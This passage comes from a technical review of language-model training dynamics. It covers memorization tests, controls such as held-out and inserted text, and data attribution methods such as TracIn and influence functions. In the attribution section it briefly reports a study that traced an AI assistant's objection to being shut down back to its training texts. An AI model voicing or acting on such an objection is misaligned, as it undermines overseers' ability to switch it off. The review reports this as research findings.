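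On a falling loss curve, the formula as written also picks the end of the drop instead of the start. Suppose the loss at six successive checkpoints is 3, 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1, and $\Delta$ is one checkpoint. The score is −2 at the third checkpoint, just before the drop, and +2 at the fourth, when the drop is over. A monitoring system would need a different formula.

The method also discards many tokens. In the addition experiment, it removed an average of 2,361 of the 5,000 tokens in each direction because their projected losses rose, and in the Wikipedia experiment it removed 6,656 of 12,600. HDBSCAN then excluded more tokens as outliers, and the shares of carry digits in the table don't include these. Kangaslahti and colleagues take the removals as a sign that any one direction is irrelevant to many tokens. But if a token's loss rises in a direction, that direction clearly affects it, and removing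 such tokens makes the rest look more alike.

The purity figures also need some caution because POLCA clusters the tokens separately for each direction and reports the best result, whereas raw loss is clustered only once. Random directions, with as many clusterings to choose from as POLCA, reached a purity of 0.902. So most of the improvement over raw loss doesn't depend on the Hessian, although the late breakthroughs largely do.

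It is not known whether any of this works in large models. The Hessian calculations take a lot of compute, and the method needs frequent checkpoints. In the addition experiment, the researchers measured the losses every 20 steps. At that rate, a run as long as Pythia's would need 7,150 checkpoints instead of 154. For a model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, those checkpoints would take up about 100 terabytes. Directions that take less compute to find may be good enough for some purposes, as the random ones suggest, but fewer checkpoints would make sudden changes harder to distinguish from gradual ones.

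POLCA is also retrospective. It chooses some directions late in training and applies them to earlier checkpoints, and it selects which directions and tokens to keep based on how they change over the whole run. Developers could get a warning during training by forming groups from a finished model and following the same tokens in the next one. Chang and colleagues found that tokens behave similarly in repeated runs, which makes this plausible for models of the same size and design. But there would be no group to follow for a skill that no earlier model had learned.

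## Telling memorization from a learned skill

When the losses on a group of tokens drop together, the model may have memorized a text that the tokens come from rather than learned a skill. Suppose an evaluation set contains 40 passages from the same software licence. If a model memorizes the licence, its losses on all those passages fall at about the same time, and an algorithm that clusters loss curves will put them in one group. Someone watching that group might mistake the drop for a new legal or technical skill, although the model can only recite the licence.

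### Three definitions of memorization

Verbatim memorization means that a model can reproduce part of its training text word for word. When a model memorizes a passage, its losses on neighbouring tokens all fall close to zero, even on tokens that nobody could guess. Random digits are a good test because a model that hasn't seen them can't average less than $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats per digit. If the loss on the digits of a phone number falls to 0.1, the model has stored the number.

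Extractable memorization is a yes-or-no test of whether a model can reproduce a training passage. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) gave a model the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and had it continue with the most probable token at each step. They counted the sequence as memorized if the next 32 tokens all matched. A token with a loss below 0.69 nats has a probability above 50%, so it must be the most probable one, and a passage must be extractable once all 32 losses are below that level. A single difficult token can delay extraction for a long time. Even if the model gets each token right 98% of the time, independently, it gets all 32 right only 52% of the time.

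Counterfactual memorization is the difference that training on a text made to the model's predictions of it:

$$m = \ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}$$

$\ell_{\text{with}}$ is the actual model's loss on a text, and $\ell_{\text{without}}$ is the loss it would have had without training on that text. This definition needs two loss curves, which separate when the model trains on the text. A passage can be extractable without being memorized in this sense. For example, most models could continue a list of numbers from 1 to 32 up to 64, even if that exact list wasn't in their training data.

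### What happens after the model sees a text

Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, trained models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters and measured the share of training tokens they predicted correctly as their first choice. Larger models needed fewer passes through a 103-million-token set of Wikipedia articles to predict 90% of the tokens correctly. They also memorized more before their performance on unseen text began to worsen. One of the smaller models learned nouns and numbers faster than verbs and adjectives, perhaps because names and numbers help identify a particular passage.

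To study forgetting, the researchers trained a model once on a held-out batch of text and then resumed training on the ordinary data. Accuracy on the batch fell quickly at first and then levelled off, at a higher level in larger models. Memory accounts for only part of this remaining accuracy, because a model that has completely forgotten a text can still guess many of its words, and larger models guess better. In many of these experiments the loss kept rising after accuracy had levelled off. A token's loss can therefore change a lot while its accuracy, which records only whether the guess is right, stays the same.

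*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) separates memorization from general improvement using difference-in-differences, a method from economics. It compares the change in loss on texts the model has just trained on with the change over the same period on texts it never saw. If loss falls from 3.0 to 2.5 nats on the trained texts and from 3.1 to 2.9 on the unseen texts, then 0.2 nats of the first drop are general improvement and the other 0.3 are memorization. The method assumes that both losses would have changed by the same amount if the model hadn't trained on the first set of texts.

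"Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles" measured memorization in Pythia models using about 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones. Memorization was strongest just after a model trained on a text, then faded and levelled off after about 25,000 steps. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, retained nothing measurable. The models best retained texts from the end of the first pass through the data, probably because updates are smaller by then and overwrite less. The method estimates average memorization for batches of text, and these averages were predictable across model sizes. For example, the pattern in the 410-million-parameter model predicted the pattern in the 12-billion-parameter model well.

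*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) gives a more detailed record. The researchers wrote 120 passages about fictional things, such as a government of Mars, and added them to the training data of OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. In one condition, the model saw the same passage ten times, 100 training steps apart. They then measured the probability the model assigned to key phrases in the original sentence, in a paraphrase, and in a new sentence that required combining several parts of the passage.

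Each exposure lowered the loss on the key phrase within a few steps, and the loss then slowly rose again, producing a sawtooth curve. The drop was largest for the original sentence, smaller for the paraphrase and smallest for the combination. Forgetting followed the logarithm of time, so roughly the same share of the gain disappeared between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. When the model saw a different paraphrase each time, the gap between the original sentence and its paraphrase almost vanished, and forgetting was usually slower.

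The researchers suggest that a model learns a fact if it sees the fact again before the gain from the previous exposure has worn off. The gains then add up until the right answer becomes the most probable one. This would look sudden to anyone who checks only the model's answers, although the loss had been falling in a sawtooth pattern for a long time. Pythia's checkpoints are too far apart to show the ten separate drops in this experiment, and might show only one small drop.

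A drop in a token's loss that soon reverses is weak evidence of memorization, since many training texts would keep reinforcing a useful skill. The evidence is weak because losses on unseen text also rise and fall, and a text that appears hundreds of times in training is reinforced as much as a skill.

### Plateaus in learning facts

Loss can also plateau and then drop suddenly when a model learns facts, which is the pattern the quantization model predicts for skills. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a 44-million-parameter model on short biographies of invented people, each with six attributes, such as a university and an employer. Each attribute had 25 sentence templates. For every person, the researchers used 20 of them in training and kept 5 for testing, so a model that had only memorized sentences would fail the test.

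They also calculated the best possible loss for a model that knows which universities exist but not who attended each one. With 200 equally likely universities, this is $\ln 200 = 5.3$ nats, and the average over all six attributes is about 6.8. Any loss below that requires knowledge of particular people.

The loss quickly fell to a plateau, then dropped again as the model learned which attributes belonged to which person. The length of the plateau was almost proportional to the number of people. During the plateau, the model was learning to attend to the person's name when predicting an attribute. To test whether this caused the plateau, the researchers trained a new model from scratch using the attention patterns of a model that had already passed it, and the new model's loss did not plateau.

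So the loss on the facts dropped because the model had learned a general skill of looking facts up by name and had also stored the facts themselves. It had been learning the lookup skill while the loss was still flat. Testing with held-out templates rules out memorized sentences, but it can't separate these two causes.

If a model's loss falls on familiar cases but rises on new ones, the model is probably memorizing answers. Learning a skill such as addition should lower the loss on new cases too. When one model began to learn facts about people in its training data, it also began to give confident wrong answers about people who weren't in the data, which raised its loss on them.

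### How much a model can store

Memorization matters partly because language models have the capacity for it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this capacity by training small models on random tokens. Random text has no patterns, so a model can only predict it by storing it. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 704 bits of information. The largest model in their table, with 6.9 million parameters, stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences. Across models, the capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter.

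The number of bits a model can memorize per parameter depends on the task and the model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits per parameter, which came from synthetic facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels and measured only 0.78 bits per parameter.

Even at the highest figure, a model can store very little compared with the size of its training data. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token, so memorization can hardly affect the average loss. But the model could use the same capacity on a few texts and lower the loss by 10 bits on each of 3 billion tokens. Those tokens are only 0.02% of the data, but a search for sudden drops in single-token loss might find them.

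For ordinary text, Morris and colleagues needed to subtract what a model could predict without having seen the passage. They used a second model as a reference and defined the memorized information in text $x$ as

$$m(x) = \max\big(0,\; \ell_{\text{ref}}(x) - \ell_{\text{target}}(x)\big)$$

where each $\ell$ is the total loss on the text in bits. If the reference has a loss of 40 bits on a passage and the model under study has 25, the model has memorized 15 bits of it.

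In one study, researchers carefully removed duplicates from the training data and tested how often models could complete a passage. With enough training data, the models completed training passages no more often than passages they had never seen, so all the successful "extractions" were just good predictions. This is strong evidence that extracting a passage from a model doesn't prove the model memorized it, at least for text without duplicates.

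### Can anyone predict which texts a model will memorize?

Biderman and colleagues tried to predict which sequences a large model will have memorized by the end of training, using either a small model or an early checkpoint of the large one. In the table, precision is the share of predicted sequences that the finished 12-billion-parameter Pythia model memorized. Recall is the share of its memorized sequences that the prediction included.

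| Source of the prediction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters, finished | 95.6% | 19.7% |
| 410 million, finished | 94.0% | 40.1% |
| 1.4 billion, finished | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| 6.9 billion, finished | 88.4% | 79.5% |
| 12 billion, after 16% of training | 91.8% | 50.0% |
| 12 billion, after 86% of training | 94.3% | 91.6% |

If a small model has memorized a sequence, the large one almost certainly will too. If the small model hasn't, that is only weak evidence that the large one won't. A developer who wants to keep private data out of a model needs high recall, which in the Pythia experiments took most of the compute of the full run. (An early draft of the paper reported much higher recall for partial runs because of an error in the analysis code.) The experiments also made prediction easier, since all Pythia models train on the same texts in the same order.

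Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, had more success with the loss itself. They took 128 passages, half of which a Pythia model could recite at the end of training. A simple classifier that used only the loss at step 10,000 classified 84.4% of them correctly for the 1-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell to 77.3% for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, because larger models also predict passages they can't recite well. Adding measurements of gradients, such as how much training on other data would raise or lower the passage's loss, increased accuracy to 90.6% and 88.3%, respectively.

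These accuracies would be much less useful in practice. If only 1 passage in 100 ends up memorized, a classifier that is right about 90% of memorized passages and 90% of the others will wrongly flag about 11 passages for each one it flags correctly.

By about step 1,000, the average loss on memorized passages with at most five copies in the training data had diverged from the loss on similar unmemorized passages. A passage with five copies scattered at random has only a 3% chance of appearing by then, so memory of the passages can't explain most of that early gap. More likely, these passages were easier to predict from the start, or the data contained near-copies that the count missed. Early loss may therefore predict which passages a model will be able to recite even if the loss doesn't measure memorization at all.

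*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) describes predicting memorization during pretraining as an open problem and argues that repetition and recency can't fully explain which texts a model retains. Memorization looks easier to predict in fine-tuning, a shorter stage of further training on a smaller dataset. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) trained a classifier on the results of one fine-tuning run, then used it to predict which sequences a model would memorize in new runs on different data, before those runs began.

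### What this implies for forecasting skills

We should expect forecasts of skills from single tokens to fail partly in the same way as forecasts of memorization. In both cases, a small model's success is much more informative than its failure, because a larger model has the capacity to learn things the small one didn't. Forecasting dangerous skills also requires high recall, so seeing no drop in a small model's loss offers little reassurance.

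But skills are probably easier to predict than the comparison suggests. Whether a model memorizes a rare text can depend on accidents such as when the text appeared and what came after it. A model learns a skill from thousands of texts, so these accidents should mostly average out. The repeated runs by Chang, Tu and Bergen support this, since learning times for unseen tokens stayed similar when the order of the text changed. Researchers can also average over many tokens that need the same skill, and the results of Lesci and colleagues suggest that averages are much easier to predict than single cases. Finally, Biderman and colleagues were predicting whether a model would get 32 tokens in a row right, and a small difference in loss can change the result of such a strict test.

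Skills are in one respect harder to check for than memorization, because nobody has a full list of the skills a model might learn or knows in advance which tokens depend on them. A developer who worries about memorization already has the texts in question and can check each one.

### Controls

The first control is held-out text, which most of the token-loss studies already use. Counterfactual memorization of a held-out passage is zero by definition.

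Held-out passages can still have copies or near-copies in the training data, so the second control is to remove those copies. Web pages quote each other, and exam questions circulate with small changes. Morris and colleagues found that 1% to 2% of sequences in an already deduplicated dataset became duplicates when cut to 64 tokens. A search for exact matches also misses paraphrases and translations.

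The third control is to write new versions of the test items after the training data has been collected. Some should change only the wording, and others should change the answer. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) shows why both are needed. The researchers inserted questions from WinoGrande, a test of common sense, into their models' training data. The models did worse on slightly altered versions with a different correct answer than on questions they had never seen. When the researchers inserted the questions in multiple-choice format but tested them as fill-in-the-blank sentences, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose.

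A related test reverses the labels in the prompt's examples, so that happy reviews are labeled negative and unhappy ones positive. A model that relies on what it learned in training will still call a happy review positive, while a model that works out the task from the examples will call it negative. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) found that models frequently switch between these two behaviors during pretraining, so testing a single checkpoint is not enough to establish how a model does the task.

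For the fourth control, developers insert test sequences into the training data. This is the main idea of Hubble, a set of open models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters. Each standard model has a second version that was trained on the same data plus inserted passages, biographies and test questions. The researchers chose at random which texts to insert and how often, from 0 to 256 times. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller training set, which had 100 billion tokens.

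Because the choice was random, differences between texts with more and fewer copies show the effect of the copies. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller set, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably lowered its loss, but the model reproduced passages word for word more often only at 16 copies. The same number of copies had less effect in a training set of 500 billion tokens. The final model had not memorized texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training. On several question sets, a single copy raised accuracy on the inserted questions but improved accuracy little or not at all on other questions from the same set.

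Results like these can serve as a calibration curve. If ten copies of an invented question lower the loss on its answer by 1 nat, and the loss on a real question drops by 4 nats, then one or two overlooked copies are unlikely to explain the drop.

The last control is a reference model that hasn't seen the test items. It also helps avoid mistaking easy items for memorized ones, because both models have a low loss on them. A much stronger reference may predict a passage better than the model that memorized it, and the formula above would then give zero. A weaker one may lack the skill being tested, and the formula would then count that skill as memorization. Ideally, the reference would have the same size and training data, minus the test items and their near-copies, but a second full training run is usually too expensive. Hubble's pairs provide one of the few such comparisons.

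### A worked example

Take the question "How many grams of sodium hydroxide are in 250 mL of a 0.2 molar solution?" The solution contains 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 moles, and a mole weighs 40 grams, so the answer is 2 grams. Suppose the loss on the token "2" falls from 3.0 to 0.3 nats between two checkpoints, meaning its probability rises from 5% to 74%. The model seems to have learned to do this kind of calculation.

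To check for memorization, someone rewords the question: "A flask holds a quarter of a litre of NaOH solution at 0.2 moles per litre. What mass of NaOH does it contain?" A third version asks about 500 mL of a 0.3 molar solution, where the answer is 6 grams. The invented losses below show three possible results.

| Version of the question | Before | After: memorized wording | After: stored answer | After: learned calculation |
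|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Reworded, same amounts | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reworded, new amounts | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 0.6 |

In the first result, the loss fell by 2.7 nats on the original wording but by only 0.2 on the paraphrase. About 2.5 nats of the drop therefore depend on the wording, which means the model has memorized the question. In the second, the improvement extends to the paraphrase but not to new amounts. The loss on the third version rose, as it would if the model now tended to answer "2" to any question of this kind. Only the third result is evidence that the model can do the calculation.

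One paraphrase is not enough, because it might have a higher loss just from clumsy wording or an unusual term. Twenty would be better, and a reference model that has seen neither the original nor the paraphrases could show whether the paraphrases are harder. It also makes sense to keep tracking the loss on the paraphrases after finding that the model memorized the original, because the model may still learn the calculation later, when the loss on the original is already too low to show it.

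### When the fact is the capability

The controls work well for calculation because a rule gives the right answer in new cases. Facts such as the boiling point of a particular solvent or the name of a supplier don't follow from a rule, so a model can give them only if they appeared in its training text. Under the counterfactual definition, this is memorization, because the model could not give the facts if those texts were removed from training. For many purposes, though, the ability to recall such facts is the capability of interest.

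Zucchet and colleagues say a model has memorized a sentence if it can recite "Paris is the capital of France," and has knowledge if it can use the fact in any context. The paraphrase test still works under this definition, but the test with new amounts doesn't carry over because a fact like this has no new cases to try. Researchers can instead check whether the model can use the fact in other ways, for example by combining it with a second fact.

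Results are mixed on whether models can use what they learned when it is asked for in a different form. Wei and colleagues trained some models on varied paraphrases of each biography. At high numbers of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases was better at giving personal details from a name alone than the one trained on exact copies. But training on paraphrases of a multiple-choice exam question didn't enable a model to answer the original. The direction of the question can matter too. After training on chat logs, models could sometimes match a description of a person to the right username, with up to 34% accuracy among ten options, but were close to chance at matching a username to the right description.

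Memorization alone can be a safety risk. If a model has memorized a dangerous laboratory protocol, a user can follow it even if the model can't adapt it to different equipment. A monitoring system that discarded every drop in loss caused by memorization would miss this risk. It would be better to record those drops separately, along with the results for paraphrases and altered versions, because reciting a protocol and being able to adapt it pose different risks.

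## Tracing a drop in loss to the training data

When the losses on 50 tokens drop at the same time, the tokens may depend on the same skill, but the timing alone isn't enough to tell. Data attribution, which estimates how much particular training examples changed a given prediction, can provide more evidence. If the same training examples lowered the loss on most of the 50 tokens and had little effect on other tokens, the drop probably has a common cause in the data, which makes a shared skill more likely.

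Drops in loss on memorized texts also have a common cause, but researchers can distinguish memorization from a skill by reading the training examples that attribution finds. If these are near-copies of the test passages, they suggest memorization. Varied texts that follow the same rule suggest that the model has learned a skill.

### The effect of one training step

Suppose that a model takes a training step on a single example $z$. The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss on $z$, by a distance proportional to the learning rate $\eta$. If the step is small, the loss on another token $x$ changes by

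$$\Delta \ell_x \approx -\eta\,\nabla \ell_x \cdot \nabla \ell_z$$

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds the results. For example, in a network with only three parameters, trained at a learning rate of 0.01, a token $x$ might have the gradient (2, −1, 0).

| Training example | Its gradient | Inner product with the gradient of $x$ | Change in the loss on $x$ |
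|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1, 4) | 6 − 1 + 0 = 5 | −0.05 nats |
| B | (−1, 2, 5) | −2 − 2 + 0 = −4 | +0.04 nats |
| C | (0, 0, 6) | 0 | 0 |

A step on example A raises the probability of the correct token by about 5%, and a step on B lowers it by about 4%. A step on C has no effect, even though C has the longest gradient, because the loss on $x$ doesn't depend on the third parameter. Gradient clustering uses the same inner product but first rescales each gradient to length 1.

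The gradient of the mean loss over a group of tokens is the mean of their gradients, so a single inner product gives an example's effect on the whole group. But an example that lowers the loss on one of 50 tokens by 0.5 nats and doesn't affect the rest changes the mean as much as an example that lowers all 50 losses by 0.01 nats, and only the drop across all 50 is evidence of a common cause.

There is a theoretical reason to expect common causes. Minniti and colleagues apply the same formula to the average update over all training examples. Examples that need the same missing skill have partly aligned gradients, so their combined contribution grows in proportion to how common they are. Unrelated examples have no systematic effect.

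### From single steps to a whole run

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) extended the formula to a whole training run with a method called TracIn, which adds up an example's effect on the loss on $x$ over every step that used the example. If a model trained on one example at a time and we could measure each step's effect exactly, all the examples' contributions would add up to the total drop in the loss on $x$. Real training uses batches, so TracIn divides each step's first-order effect among the examples in the batch. In a small network that recognized handwritten digits, the predicted change at each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change.

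Calculating this for every step would mean replaying the whole run, so the practical version uses saved checkpoints:

$$\text{TracIn}(z,x) \approx \sum_i \eta_i\,\nabla \ell_z(\theta_i)\cdot\nabla \ell_x(\theta_i)$$

where $\theta_i$ are the parameters at checkpoint $i$. A positive score means that $z$ lowered the loss on $x$. The sum treats the example as if the model had seen it once at each checkpoint, so researchers can also calculate it for texts that were never in the training data.

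Influence functions, an older technique from statistics, estimate something different: how the loss on $x$ would change if $z$ had counted for slightly more and training had then run to completion. The formula is

$$I(z,x) = -\nabla \ell_x^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_z$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the training loss. The inverse Hessian corrects for the fact that training on all the other examples partly undoes whatever $z$ does. In directions where the training loss curves steeply, it undoes almost everything. In flat directions, most of the change remains.

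This correction can change the sign of the result. Suppose the training loss in the example above has curvatures of 10, 0.5 and 1 along the three parameters. Dividing A's gradient by these gives (0.3, 2, 4), and its inner product with (2, −1, 0) is −1.4 instead of 5. So although a single step on A lowers the loss on $x$, giving A more weight throughout training would raise it.

For a model with 52 billion parameters, the Hessian would have about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries, too many to store or invert. Researchers approximate it one layer at a time, with products of much smaller matrices. They also add a constant, called damping, to every curvature, because many curvatures are close to zero and dividing by a curvature of 0.0001 would multiply that part of the gradient by 10,000. A more basic problem is that the formula assumes the model has settled at a minimum of the training loss, which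 is clearly untrue of a checkpoint in the middle of a loss drop.

The two methods also treat duplicates differently. If the training data contain 40 copies of a software licence, TracIn gives credit to each copy. An influence function would give each copy a score near zero, even though together they caused the drop, because removing one copy would change almost nothing while the other 39 remained.

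### Searching the pretraining data

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied the technique to models with up to 52 billion parameters. One answer it traced was an AI assistant's objection to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training texts shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the top text was a scene from a novel in which a ship's lonely computer asks the crew to stay. Influence in large models therefore depends less on wording, and a search for similar phrases would miss many of the causes.

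A small share of texts had much more influence than the rest, but no handful of texts accounted for a typical prediction. Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of the training data. They also warned that their method would probably fail to capture the formation of complex circuits, the internal mechanisms behind many skills. Someone investigating a sudden drop in loss wants to explain how these circuits form.

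In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues searched all 160 billion tokens in the pretraining set of a model with 8 billion parameters. Their method, TrackStar, compares gradients after compressing each one to 65,536 numbers and rescaling it to length 1. They tested it on facts such as which country Carleton College is in.

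TrackStar was worse than an ordinary keyword search at finding passages that state a fact, but better at finding passages that make the model more likely to predict it. Many of the passages it found didn't contain the fact but supported the answer indirectly, for example by reinforcing a common name or a type of relationship. A text about other American colleges might have this effect on the Carleton question. As models grew and trained on more data, the passages that influenced a prediction were more often ones that stated the fact.

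Retraining an 8-billion-parameter model without particular passages would have taken too much compute, so the researchers tested influence with a single extra training step. They trained the finished model on one retrieved passage and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. This test favours gradient-based methods, since the first-order formula predicts the effect of exactly this kind of step. It also measures which passages would help the finished model, and these may differ from the ones that taught it the fact.

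The experiment shows how much harder attribution becomes at scale. TRAK, an earlier method, scored 0.401 when it had to pick the right sentences from among about 300 distractors, but 0.001 with 19.6 million candidates. A score of 1 means that a sentence stating the fact always comes first. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions did poorly in most of their tests. They argue that part of the problem is the definition of influence functions, because a change in a model's parameters needn't change its behaviour.

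### Influence that changes during training

Giving a training example a single score for a whole run assumes that it always helps or always hurts. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*. They avoided computing the inverse Hessian by making many small random changes to a checkpoint's parameters and recording whether the losses on two examples rose and fell together. If the losses move together, training on one example should help with the other.

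Their theory predicts that influence can peak while a model moves from one solution to another. Let $\pi$ be the probability of the new solution, and let $d_x$ and $d_z$ be the differences in loss between the two solutions on $x$ and $z$. The transition adds

$$\pi(1-\pi)\,d_x\,d_z$$

to the covariance of the two losses. If both losses fall by 2 nats, this is 0.19 when $\pi$ is 0.05 and reaches 1 when $\pi$ is 0.5. The peak is largest for the examples whose losses change most, so it could help identify which tokens belong to a transition.

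The researchers first trained a small network to list the features of eight plants and animals. While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, training on "dog" helped it with "sparrow". Later, when it was learning to separate mammals from birds, training on "dog" made it worse at "sparrow". Retraining without "dog" gave a similar pattern, so the switch from helping to hurting wasn't an artefact of the method.

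The smallest Pythia model showed similar changes. Opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training, then began to interfere with each other as the model learned to tell them apart. The influence of tokens that complete a repeated sequence on one another began to grow at about step 128, kept growing for roughly 30,000 steps, and then declined.

If an example lowers the loss on a token by 0.05 nats early in training and raises it by 0.05 nats later, its total TracIn score is zero, even if the early effect got the model past a plateau. To explain a drop between steps 20,000 and 21,000, researchers should therefore add up only the effects in that interval.

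Which data matter also changes over a full run. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) measured how far each example moved a model towards its final parameters. Across 18 Pythia runs, literature tended to have more influence early in training, and science and technology texts later. The method needs the final parameters, so it can't give a warning during the run. Its scores are also least accurate early in training, when many of the sharpest drops in loss occur. In the 70-million-parameter model, scores calculated from checkpoints had a correlation of 0.62 with exact ones between steps 1,000 and 2,000, compared with 0.95 between steps 100,000 and 101,000.

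### Changing the data

Attribution scores are only estimates, so it is more convincing to change the training data, repeat part of the run and see whether the drop moves.

Lee, Smith and colleagues trained a 3-million-parameter model and quadrupled the weight of tokens that complete a repeated sequence, for 500 steps at a time. In the unmodified run, the attention heads that copy such sequences formed at about step 7,000. Extra weight from step 4,000 or 5,000 made them form sooner, in one case by step 5,000. Extra weight in the first 1,500 steps delayed the heads or prevented them from forming properly. All the runs had the same starting point and data order, so the timing of the extra weight caused the differences. The periods when extra weight speeds up or disrupts formation might differ with another seed.

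Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, calculated how much whole training texts influenced particular attention heads in Pythia models of 14 million to 160 million parameters. Removing the most influential texts made the heads emerge later, and duplicating those texts made them emerge earlier. The removed texts were at most 10% of the data in the period when the heads emerged. Removing or duplicating the same number of random texts had little effect. The influential texts were highly repetitive, and included XML, LaTeX and strings of gibberish.

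Texts that were influential for one copying head were often influential for others, but much less so for heads with different functions. The same kind of overlap is worth looking for in a group of tokens. The pattern carried over to larger models. Artificial texts modeled on the texts that influenced the 14-million-parameter model strengthened copying heads in the 160-million-parameter model by about 10%.

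Wang and colleagues made validation loss on ordinary text fall 11% faster by choosing samples according to learning time. In a second experiment, they predicted each sample's future loss from its earlier loss curve and kept adjusting the mixture throughout a run of 5 billion tokens, which made training about 1.12 times as fast. Both experiments compared the new mixture only with the original one, so another way of selecting moderately difficult texts might have worked just as well.

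Their results were much stronger on artificial arithmetic problems. They first trained a model for 400,000 steps and sorted the problems into 100 bins by when the model learned them. They then resumed training from three checkpoints, each time moving 10 percentage points of the sampling probability from problems the model had learned early to a bin it was about to learn.

| Training resumed at step | Most useful bins (of 100) | Speedup in reaching a set target |
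|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 25 to 30 | 2.32 times |
| 200,000 | 50 to 60 | 3.42 times |
| 300,000 | 70 to 90 | 5.58 times |

The extra examples made the drops happen earlier but did not make them larger. The fitted learning times became earlier, while the peak speed at which each loss fell stayed about the same. This fits the idea that a model needs a certain amount of relevant training before a drop occurs, and that it reaches that amount sooner with more relevant data.

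Problems far too hard for the model at its current stage did little to help it learn. When the researchers replaced the correct answers with wrong ones for problems that the original model never learned, which made up 5% of the data, the validation loss hardly changed over the next 10,000 steps. When they did the same for problems the model already knew, it forgot some of those problems but then improved at about the same rate as before.

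These interventions show that the choice of data affects when losses drop, which correlations alone can't establish. They are weaker evidence that the tokens in a bin share a skill, because Wang and colleagues grouped tokens by when their loss dropped. In the arithmetic task, that timing largely reflects the length of the expression, so each bin contains similar problems. In ordinary text, a bin mixes many skills, and researchers can only reweight whole samples, since a model needs the earlier tokens to predict the later ones. That may be why the gain on ordinary text was only 11%.

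### Checking the scores against retraining

The standard test of an attribution method is to remove some training data, retrain, and compare the actual changes in loss with the predicted ones. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *MathaMAGICal* while models were learning a skill. They trained models of 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch, half on web text and half on arithmetic. The test problems required adding and then multiplying, as in (7 + 45) × 3 = 156. This combination never appeared in training.

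A method called MAGIC follows a training example's effect through every later update. Applying it to a full training run produced numbers too large for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which stops at about $10^{38}$. The running total grew by at least 0.4% at each step, which multiplies it by about $10^{53}$ over 30,518 steps. Limiting the growth kept the numbers usable, but the predictions were useless. Over windows of 100 steps, the predictions were very good, though somewhat worse just as the skill first appeared.

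*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found another source of error. Most formulas assume SGD, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's updates using earlier gradients. Adapting the formula to AdamW made predictions for GPT-2 much more accurate. Accuracy also improved when the learning rate was lower and fewer steps remained in the run.

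The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss. The arithmetic tests removed sets of training blocks, and the GPT-2 tests removed one example from one step, so the two groups of numbers aren't directly comparable.

| Method | Setting | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient inner products at one checkpoint | arithmetic, short windows | near 0 |
| MAGIC | arithmetic, 100-step windows, 152 million parameters | 0.86 to 0.99 |
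| MAGIC with limited growth | arithmetic, full run, 86 million parameters | 0.17 to 0.22 |
| Formula for SGD | GPT-2, further training on Wikipedia text | 0.37 to 0.48 |
| Formula for AdamW | GPT-2, further training on Wikipedia text | 0.73 to 0.84 |

In the first row, a single checkpoint's gradients couldn't predict the outcome of even a short window, which is evidence against the simplest approach, although the inner-product formula may describe one small step well. Pythia's checkpoints are mostly 1,000 steps apart, so explaining a drop between two of them would probably require repeating that part of the run and analysing it in shorter pieces.

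Even accurate scores may apply to only one run. When the researchers changed the seed, batch size or optimizer, the new rankings of individual blocks of text had almost no correlation with the original rankings (−0.01 to 0.09). However, worked examples and isolated facts such as "88 × 2 = 176" were consistently overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. Attribution can therefore show what kind of text a skill depends on, but a list of the 20 documents that "caused" it would probably change in the next run.

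Removing a whole kind of data gave the clearest results. Models that had just begun to solve the test problems answered 0 of 200 correctly after further training without the worked examples, compared with 148 when the same amount of random data was removed instead. Without the isolated facts, they answered 126 correctly. But the test problems had the same format as the worked examples, and models that were up to 99% accurate in familiar formats solved at most 2% of similar problems in plain English. The worked examples may therefore have taught the models the format as much as the arithmetic.

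### When the cause is spread out

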